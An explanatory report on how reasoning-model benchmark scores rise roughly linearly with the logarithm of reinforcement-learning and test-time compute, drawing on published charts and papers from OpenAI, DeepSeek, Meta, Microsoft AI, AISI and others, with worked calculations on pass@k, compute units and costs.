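# Log-linear returns to reinforcement-learning compute in reasoning models

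## How reasoning models are trained, and how to read a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Since 2024, AI laboratories have published curves in which these models' scores rise by a roughly constant number of percentage points each time the computation used for RL increases tenfold. This pattern is called log-linear returns, and it became widely known through a chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of the company's first reasoning model, o1. A developer who trusts the pattern can use a small training run to estimate the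 score and cost of a larger one.

### From text prediction to checked answers

A reasoning model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed more probable. Every token serves as a training example without anyone having to grade the model's predictions.

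RL gives a much sparser signal, because the model writes a whole attempt, perhaps thousands of tokens long, before it gets a single score. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the score comes from an automatic checker, which can be a unit test for code, an answer verifier or a theorem prover. That restricts the method to problems with checkable answers, which is why so many of the published curves concern mathematics and programming.

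*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program scored each attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one or running its code against test cases, and added a reward for laying out the reasoning in the required format. The algorithm then calculated each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the average score of the 16 attempts from its score and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Training raised the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowered the probability of those with a negative one, with limits on how much the model could change in one update.

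If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (own calculation, ignoring the format reward). If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from questions it gets right in some attempts and wrong in others.

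R1-Zero's training consisted of 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The reward depended on the final answer and the layout, not on the quality of the reasoning. Still, the chain of thought grew longer during training, and Guo and colleagues saw the model increasingly check its work and try alternative approaches. The extra text helps because each token becomes input for the next, so the model can build on intermediate results instead of producing the answer in one step. But a longer chain of thought is not always better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 2026 announcement of a much stronger model, notes that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor.

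A long chain of thought uses computation every time the model answers a question. This test-time compute includes both longer reasoning and repeated attempts. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Without further training, it scored 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much test-time compute was used. For example, OpenAI's Astra announcement reports the highest score that each model reached at any effort setting.

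### Three units for RL compute

RL compute includes the computation used to generate attempts as well as to update the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which some processors (GPUs) only generate attempts, while others use each batch of attempts to update the model's parameters. Researchers measure the total in FLOP, GPU-hours or training steps.

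FLOP are floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, estimate them from the number of parameters, N. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N. Many recipes also run a frozen reference copy of the model to stop the trained one from drifting too far, which adds 2N. The total is 8N per token without the reference copy and 10N with it, compared with 6N in pretraining. The total also depends on which tokens are counted. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) counts 2N for every generated token, including those in discarded attempts, and 6N only for tokens in the batch the recipe keeps. By that count, a recipe that has no reference copy and discards half its tokens uses 10N per kept token instead of 8N (own calculation).

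GPU-hours are closer than FLOP to what a laboratory pays for, but they depend on the chip and on how busy it is. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL training at 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Their own longest run also took 100,000 GPU-hours, but on the newer GB200, so the two runs involved different amounts of arithmetic. They found that a scheduling method with less idle time approached its final score considerably faster per GPU-hour. A FLOP count excludes idle time. Shen and colleagues chose FLOP for that reason, though they grant that time matters for the real cost.

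Training steps are the easiest unit to record but the hardest to compare. Guo and colleagues count one update on 512 attempts as a step, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, count a round of 8,192 attempts, which the algorithm splits into several updates. Steps can also change in size within a run. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's attempts from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the response length jumped. On a chart with steps on the horizontal axis, this looks like a sudden gain in ability, but each later step could also use far more compute. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* still uses steps as its main unit because response length varies with training progress and task difficulty, and the paper aims to separate the speed of learning from that effect.

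### Pass@1 and pass@k

The vertical axis needs the same care. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, averaged over a benchmark. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem with p = 0.1 has a pass@16 of about 81%. Unlike the majority vote above, which has to produce a single answer, pass@16 counts a success even if 15 of the 16 attempts were wrong and nobody could tell which one was right.

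The benchmark's pass@k averages this formula over problems, and it cannot be calculated from the average pass@1. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled software, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, four attempts would have solved about 96% (own calculation). The model evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and retrying does little for either kind.

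RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Cheng and colleagues trained an open 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, however, the base model solved 90% and the trained model 83.3%. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, both measures rose. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, RL kept raising pass@1 while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. A rising pass@1 curve is therefore good evidence that a model has become more reliable, but weaker evidence that it can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

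### The formula and what it costs

Log-linear returns have a simple equation:

R = a + b log10(C)

R is the score in percentage points and C is the compute. The slope b is the number of points gained each time compute increases tenfold. The constant a is the score the line would give at one unit of compute, and has little meaning by itself. Some papers use natural logarithms, and multiplying their slopes by 2.3 converts them to points per tenfold increase.

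To find the price of a gain of d points, write the equation for the old compute C and the new compute C′ and subtract one from the other. The constant drops out:

d = b log10(C′/C), and so C′/C = 10^(d/b)

Each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, estimated two slopes from OpenAI's o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold step. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold step. These are estimates because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so Ord had to infer the hundredfold range.

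The table gives the compute multiples that follow (own calculation, assuming that the line stays straight and nothing else about the system changes).

| Gain in points | Slope 16.5 (RL compute) | Slope 30 (test-time compute) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 20 | 16 times | 4.6 times |
| 30 | 66 times | 10 times |
| 60 | 4,300 times | 100 times |

Because the compute axis is logarithmic, a slope a little over half as steep nearly squares the multiple of compute needed for the same gain, and small errors in the slope have large effects. Ord rounds the RL slope to half of the test-time slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and finds that a 60-point gain takes 10,000 times the compute. With a slope of 16.5, it takes 4,300 times. The multiples in the two columns also apply to different costs, since a developer pays for RL compute once per model and for test-time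 compute with every question.

If every step took the same number of GPU-hours, switching the unit from steps to GPU-hours would change only a. But attempts tend to lengthen during training, so later steps take more GPU-hours, and b depends on the unit too. Cheng and colleagues fitted one run on mathematics and code both ways. Its AIME 2024 slope is about 31 points per tenfold increase in steps and 22 per tenfold increase in GPU-hours (converted from their natural-log figures). Ten more points would then take 2.1 times the steps or 2.9 times the GPU-hours. Slopes from two laboratories can be compared directly only if both used the same unit.

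### Reading the horizontal axis

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications. The distance from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours is the same as from 10,000 to 100,000, though the second interval contains ten times as many hours. Log-linear returns appear as a straight line on such an axis. On a linear axis, the same data would rise steeply at first and then flatten, because an extra GPU-hour at 10,000 hours adds only a tenth of what it added at 1,000.

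Ord had made this point earlier, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Most readers know logarithmic axes from charts of Moore's law, which describes the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Those charts have a logarithmic vertical axis and show years on the horizontal axis, so a straight line means that the number of transistors is growing exponentially, and the chart makes progress look less dramatic than it is. In the o1 charts, the horizontal axis is logarithmic. A straight line there means that compute must grow exponentially for the score to rise at a steady rate, and the chart makes the result look better than it is. Ord notes that "log-linear" is the technical name for charts of the Moore's law kind, whereas RL researchers use it for charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis.

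Brute force would be expected to require exponentially growing compute, but refined methods can too, so Ord does not conclude that o1 is brute force. The line cannot stay straight indefinitely because scores cannot exceed 100%. It is the middle of an S-shaped curve.

A method that reaches every score with a third of the compute moves the whole line on these charts to the left. At a slope of 16.5, this raises the score by about 8 points for any given amount of compute (own calculation). Ord considers such a shift welcome but modest when the compute needed grows exponentially. He would be more impressed by a steeper slope or a higher ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out.

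These charts don't show when each model was released. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the best o1 result was 32%, and about three months later OpenAI's next model, o3, reached 88%. Measured against time, that was a capability jump, a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts. But the o3 run used more than 1,000 times the test-time compute of o1's low-compute setting, and OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. Ord thought that o3 had probably improved on o1 at equal cost, though the public data could not show by how much. A laboratory that takes three tenfold steps in compute at once can produce a jump over time while staying on the same compute curve. This leaves open whether a smooth curve also rules out a jump measured against compute, or only shows how much compute progress requires.

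## The training curves that laboratories have published

Most of the public evidence for log-linear returns comes from charts that companies released with new models. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 are the best known. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek have also published curves from their training runs, and other laboratories have described their returns without publishing curves.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3

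The o1 chart of September 2024 plots pass@1 on the AIME against RL compute for successive stages of training. OpenAI wrote that performance "consistently improves" with more RL. Ord's slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute relied on an inferred hundredfold range. The paper version of Ord's essay reproduces a copy of the chart on which OpenAI marked relative compute. This copy confirms the hundredfold range but does not give absolute amounts.

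OpenAI reports AIME results out of 15 problems, so a slope of 16.5 points means the model solves about two and a half more problems with each tenfold increase in training compute (own calculation). The curve ends at about 66%, some 8 points below the 74% that OpenAI reported for o1 elsewhere in the announcement. OpenAI did not explain the difference. It could come from more training, or from longer reasoning, since OpenAI generally tested o1 at its highest test-time setting.

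OpenAI showed a second chart in April 2025, during the livestream that launched o3. It plots o1 and o3 together on another version of the AIME. Ord reads it as showing three tenfold increases in compute during o1's training and one more during o3's, with the score rising from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase (own calculation), close to the slope of the first chart. The second chart is better evidence because it covers twice as many tenfold increases. It isn't independent confirmation, though, since most of its range is again o1's training.

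Even the quantity on the horizontal axis has to be inferred, because the presenters explained nothing beyond what the chart showed, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes. Epoch AI thinks the axis probably shows RL compute. The earliest o1 point has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scores around 25% on the AIME. If the axis included pretraining, that point would be a model with very little pretraining, which would probably fail at the AIME. Epoch AI adds that outsiders don't know how OpenAI measures RL compute.

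The last tenfold step is also harder to interpret because o1 and o3 may differ in more than RL compute. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had added an order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", so some of o3's gain could come from thinking longer on each question. OpenAI had also trained o3 to use tools, and did not state in the announcement whether the two models started from the same base model. If any of these changes raised the AIME score, RL compute contributed less to the gain over that step than the chart suggests. This objection applies less to the three tenfold steps within o1's training.

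OpenAI's results on programming have the same weakness. Its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports ratings on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. The first released version of o1, o1-preview, reached 1,258, the full o1 reached 1,673, and an early checkpoint of o3 (a copy saved partway through training) reached 2,724. OpenAI credits further RL training for the improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software problems, o3 gained 22.8 points over o1. If o3 had used exactly ten times as much RL compute and nothing else had changed, the slope would be 22.8, well above the one on the AIME (own calculation). The results are good evidence that RL improves programming, but they can't establish the shape of the returns, because the paper gives no compute figures for these models and two points fit a straight line as well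 as any other curve.

Ord knows of no OpenAI training curves on other benchmarks and so tried an indirect check. On charts of score against reasoning length, o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score. Ord attributes that reduction to the extra tenfold increase in RL compute. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which would fit that pattern if GPT-5 had used ten times o3's RL compute. Without a figure for GPT-5's RL compute, the comparison is consistent with Ord's slope but can't test it.

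### Muse Spark, R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) contains two plots with RL steps on the horizontal axis. The first shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data, and Meta describes the growth of both as log-linear. The second shows accuracy on tasks that the model did not see in training, where Meta claims only that the model improves smoothly. Because a model can improve on its training problems just by training on them, the unseen tasks are the better test of whether the skill carries over.

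Meta interprets the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL makes the model more reliable without narrowing the range of solutions it can find. The evidence for this is thin, because sixteen attempts at familiar problems may be too few to reveal a narrowing. Cheng and colleagues found that their trained model did worse than its base model when they allowed 1,024 attempts per problem.

Meta's announcement does not give a conversion from steps to FLOP or GPU-hours. The compute per step may also have varied, because Muse Spark's reasoning on some evaluations became longer, then shorter under a penalty on thinking time, then longer again. Meta calls the gains "predictable". This would be a stronger claim than calling them smooth if it meant that Meta had forecast the final score from an early part of the run, but the announcement includes no such forecast.

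DeepSeek disclosed much more about its recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the paper by Guo and colleagues, plots R1-Zero's AIME score against training steps, for single attempts and for a majority vote among 16, and gives the batch size, learning rate and length limits. Epoch AI describes the rise as roughly log-linear, even though the score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. On a logarithmic axis, the stretch from step 8,200 to the end of training at step 10,400 is about a tenth as wide as a tenfold increase in steps (own calculation). Training after a late change to the recipe therefore takes up little of the chart, even if it uses many GPU-hours.

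A logarithmic axis cannot show step zero, so the number of tenfold increases such a curve covers depends on which early checkpoint is plotted first. A 10,000-step run covers two tenfold increases if the plot starts at step 100 and three if it starts at step 10.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the most revealing account of how a laboratory produces a long curve. Its opening chart shows pass@1 rising during RL on the 2025 AIME, SWE-bench Verified, and a hard subset of the programming test LiveCodeBench. Microsoft AI describes the gains as log-linear and sustained over many thousands of steps. For AIME and LiveCodeBench, each point averages three adjacent checkpoints, which reduces noise.

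A second chart of the rise in the mathematics and programming score shows that training was interrupted. Small numerical differences between the software that generated attempts and the software that trained the model sometimes accumulated until the score collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the parameters were already faulty many steps before the collapse. Instead, the engineers collected about a million successful chains of thought from the RL run, trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them, and resumed RL from there. They used the same method to transfer progress to newer base models.

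Microsoft AI also changed other parts of the recipe during training. It raised the maximum length of an attempt from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in four doublings, lowered the learning rate at longer lengths, and, at the last stage, removed a penalty on long answers. If typical attempts also lengthened, later steps would have taken more GPU-hours, so the curve would be flatter against GPU-hours than against steps.

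This curve measures the return to a whole engineering effort. Newer base models could have raised the score by themselves, and a count of RL steps leaves out the compute used for imitation training between RL runs. The curve is good evidence that a well-staffed laboratory can keep a score rising for thousands of steps by repairing and improving the system as it goes, but much weaker evidence of what a developer would gain by running one fixed recipe with ten times the compute.

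The SWE-bench curve is valuable because it goes beyond contest problems, but the training mix still included mathematics, science and contest programming. Microsoft AI found that these problems stabilised the run and improved performance on software tasks, while the software tasks did not affect performance on the other problems. The slope on SWE-bench therefore depends partly on how much the model trains on problems other than software tasks.

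### Statements without curves

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the broadest claim about RL returns. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that RL has no publicly known scaling law. Amodei answered that other companies had reported results on mathematics contests that were "log-linear in how long we've trained it", and that Anthropic saw this as well: "it's not just math contests. It's a wide variety of RL tasks."

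If Amodei is right, the pattern is much more general than the published charts can show. He sees data that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take his claim seriously. But he named no benchmarks, slopes or ranges of compute, and the company he leads has a commercial interest in the claim.

He also said that RL was showing the same scaling as pretraining, which can be true only in a loose sense. Pretraining laws usually describe the model's error in predicting text. Microsoft AI, for example, fits that error with a power law that falls towards a floor. A benchmark score that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute follows a different equation. In both cases more compute gives steady improvement, but that doesn't make a benchmark score as predictable as a text-prediction error.

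In a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, because every company was still spending little on it. Tenfold increases were cheap at that scale, so laboratories could make several quickly, which helps explain why the first gains came so fast.

xAI has released some information about its RL compute, but not about how scores change with it. Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the company's statement that Grok 4 had used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. A chart in xAI's launch video, which Ord reproduces, suggests that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. The chart compares compute across generations of Grok but doesn't show scores. xAI also didn't disclose its training methods or datasets at launch, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive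 Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so any difference in score between Grok 3 and Grok 4 could come from those as well as from RL.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek similarly credited a larger computational budget for reaching results comparable to GPT-5's on reasoning benchmarks. This supports the claim that more compute improves results, but one comparison between two companies' models isn't enough to estimate the slope.

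Ord suspects that other laboratories get returns no better than OpenAI's, because their models perform at roughly the same level. This inference is weak because a laboratory with a steeper slope and less compute could reach the same score as one with a flatter slope and more compute. Differences in base models or training data could also hide a difference in slope.

### Checkpoints, separate runs and selection

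For pretraining, both Microsoft AI and Meta train separate models of different sizes and fit a curve through the results. Their RL charts instead plot successive checkpoints from a single training run. This takes much less compute, but it shows how one model's performance changes during training rather than how performance varies with model size.

A checkpoint saved after 1,000 GPU-hours of a 10,000-GPU-hour run may not be the best model obtainable with 1,000 GPU-hours. The developer chose the learning rate and the length limits for the whole run, and a shorter run with its own settings might have scored higher. If so, the curve through the checkpoints is too low on the left, and its slope overstates the gain from moving from a well-designed small run to a well-designed large one. The slope could also understate that gain if the settings suit the early part of training better than the late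 part.

Each checkpoint also starts with the parameters of the one before, so twenty points close to a line are much weaker evidence than twenty independent measurements. They can't show how much the line would move if the developer repeated the run, and the collapses at Microsoft AI suggest that it would sometimes move a lot.

RL usually also lengthens a model's reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that in competitive programming, accuracy across RL checkpoints rose linearly with the logarithm of average reasoning length. The pattern held in several RL configurations, though the paper describes it as a regularity of its own setup, not a universal law. When scores rise with RL compute, the gain can therefore come from longer reasoning as well as better reasoning. Separating the two would require testing every checkpoint at the same reasoning length,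 and OpenAI did not report the lengths behind its o1 training curve.

Companies also choose which runs to show, usually at a product launch, and they have little reason to show one that flattened early. Ord notes that laboratories often treat training curves for their best models as confidential. Several companies using different models have found that scores rise with RL, so selection is unlikely to explain the rise itself. But it could easily make the published lines look straighter and longer than those of a typical run.

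The evidence is narrower still because OpenAI, DeepSeek and Microsoft AI all used the AIME as a benchmark. Their training curves do not measure performance on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Amodei expects skills to carry over to such tasks, including planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but he expressed some remaining doubt.

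## How scores rise with more computation per question

Anyone with access to a model can vary how much computation it uses on a question, whereas only the laboratory that trained it can repeat its RL run. The evidence on test-time compute is therefore broader than the evidence on RL compute, and much of it comes from independent evaluators. The extra computation can go into one longer chain of thought or into several separate attempts, which can run in parallel to limit the waiting time. Meta does something similar in Muse Spark's "Contemplating" mode, where several agents reason in parallel. It reports better results than from one agent thinking longer, with a comparable delay.

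### Longer reasoning

The best-known measurement is the second panel of the o1 chart. Ord estimates that the AIME score rises 30 points with each tenfold increase in test-time compute, or about 9 points per doubling (own calculation). OpenAI plotted pass@1, so majority voting should not explain the rise. But OpenAI didn't describe how it varied the thinking time. The curve also ends at about 80%, above the 74% OpenAI reported for o1 elsewhere.

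In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) published an open reproduction of this kind of curve. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, to imitate 1,000 chains of thought written by one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and involved no RL. They then controlled how long the model thought. To shorten the thinking, they inserted the marker that ends the thinking stage, so the model had to answer with what it had worked out so far. To lengthen it, they blocked that marker and added the word "Wait". The model then often rechecked its work, and sometimes found a mistake.

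Forced continuation raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, but that is only two more problems out of 30, which is weak evidence. The gains also flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and too many continuations could send the model into repetitive loops. Much of the curve comes from cutting the model off early, which shows how much it loses by stopping before it is finished, not how much it would gain by continuing past its usual stopping point.

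The extra tokens alone did not raise scores. When Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker twice without adding a word, the AIME score stayed at 50%, and the score on a set of 500 easier competition problems fell from 93.0% to 90.2%.

### Agent tasks in 2026

More recent tests use much larger budgets because they run models as agents that execute commands, read the results and continue for millions of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, and the company Irregular ran such tests on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less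 from the larger budgets. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, so several tenfold increases in the budget were still affordable on these tasks.

A follow-up from July, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, suggests why the success rate rises so steadily. For 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about 5 to 10 times as many tokens (own calculation). Tasks in a benchmark differ greatly in length, so each increase in the token budget lets agents solve more of them. AISI found a lot of variation around this trend and has tested it only in these two fields.

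In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, testing six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many subjects. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, and HealthBench uses medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria. When a run exceeded the amount of text a model could process at once, the model summarised its earlier work and continued.

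The table compares the budget that published evaluations typically use with this experiment's larger budget. Where published budgets vary, it uses the highest. The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes a straight line between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Token budget | Average gain in points | Points per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
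| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the budget grew by only about 40%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off, and HealthBench scores barely changed with a budget more than 600 times as large. The averages also hide big differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

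These curves do not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because a model could submit up to 999 answers in a single run, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the run as a success if any of them was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

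### More attempts

The effect of separate attempts is easier to calculate. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it fails all k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is small, a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 0.7/p attempts, so reducing p to a tenth multiplies the number of attempts needed by about ten.

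For a single problem, this gives a steep curve on a logarithmic axis. With p = 0.001, pass@k is 1% for 10 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. But a benchmark contains problems with very different values of p, so its average pass@k rises much more evenly. The next table shows this for an invented benchmark with five equal groups of problems (own calculation).

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 | Average |
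|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 15.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 34.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 54.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 74.5% |

From 10 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase in attempts raises the average by 19.6 to 19.9 points, so the average follows an almost straight line on a logarithmic scale of attempts. Each increase moves every group to roughly where the next easier group was before, so the average rises by about one group's share of the benchmark, which is a fifth. The slope therefore depends on how widely the problems vary in difficulty. If all the problems had a similar p, the average would rise steeply within one or two tenfold increases.

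Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made the first systematic measurement of this effect. They used five sets of mathematics and programming problems and generated 10,000 attempts per problem for four of them. Taking just the first k attempts would have made pass@k depend heavily on luck. Instead, if c of the N attempts at a problem were right, they calculated the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the N would include a right one:

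1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

They then averaged the result over the problems.

For several families of models, the share of problems solved at least once rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over several tenfold increases. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, a gain of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts (own calculation). The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a model with only 160 million parameters solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

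Brown and colleagues fitted most of these curves with the equation c ≈ exp(ak^b), where c is now the share of problems solved at least once and k is the number of attempts. When a and b are negative, c approaches 100% as k grows, though in practice a model may never reach 100%. None of the eight Pythia models solved any problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, in 10,000 attempts.

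### Recognising the right answer

A right answer among 10,000 attempts is useful only if there is a way to find it. Proof checkers can do this for formal proofs, and test suites can do it for programs. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried picking answers by majority vote, with a learned scoring model, and with a combination of the two. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems that Llama-3-8B solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best score from any selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, describe the same limit for an earlier model, Minerva. Majority voting raised Minerva's mathematics score from 33.6% to 50.3% but stopped helping before 100 attempts.

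The reason is that more votes only show more reliably which answer the model gives most often. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a problem give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one. With 16 attempts, the right answer appears at least once 97% of the time, but with enough attempts the wrong answer almost always wins the vote (own calculation). As attempts increase, the score from voting therefore approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one.

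In OpenAI's results for o1, the gain from taking a vote among 64 attempts varied by subject. Voting raised the AIME score by 9 points but the GPQA Diamond score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the score on GPQA Diamond's biology questions fell slightly.

OpenAI also trained o1 further and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model generated many candidate programs. Submitting 50 of them at random would have earned 156 points on average, while choosing them with tests and a scoring function earned 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without a selection step of its own, because the contest's grader identified the best submissions.

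McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of such a grader by telling models, in half of the runs, whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Users who ask such questions seldom have an answer key, so the larger gain is a poor guide to everyday use, though it is more realistic for code and formal proofs.

Even automatic checks are sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results for the same program. The more attempts a model makes, the more chances it has to pass a faulty test by luck.

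### Where more thinking does not help

Muennighoff and colleagues found a case in which accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. They generated attempts at AIME problems until one was shorter than a set limit, and the score dropped as they raised the limit. They suspect that short attempts tend to be those in which the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, this doesn't contradict the gains from "Wait", because a model can need more time on harder problems and still benefit from having it. But comparing a model's short and long answers would be a poor way to measure the effect of extra thinking.

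The length of text a model can handle at once is another limit. When Muennighoff and colleagues prompted their model to use up to 512 reasoning steps, its response exceeded that length on 12 of the 30 problems, and the score fell sharply. Summarising the model's earlier work, as in the AISI experiments, avoids this limit but may lose details that the model needs later.

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked the medical knowledge, the grading hid further improvement, or their set-up didn't suit the task. AISI thinks more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This fits the results on software and cybersecurity, but SWE-Bench Pro allows the same kind of checking, and scores on it were nearly flat beyond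 16 million tokens.

Increasing the budget can also stop being worthwhile before scores level off. AISI and Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, because very short runs rarely succeed, and then rose. AISI had expected this pattern, because extra tokens eventually go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or reached a problem it cannot solve.

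### Skilled reasoning and brute force

The most disputed test-time result is o3's score on ARC-AGI. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results at two levels of compute. With 6 attempts per puzzle, o3 solved 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize later estimated these costs from the price of another OpenAI model. Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens at both levels, so the extra 12 points came from more attempts rather than longer ones. The score rose by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and each additional puzzle solved cost roughly $38,000 (own calculations).

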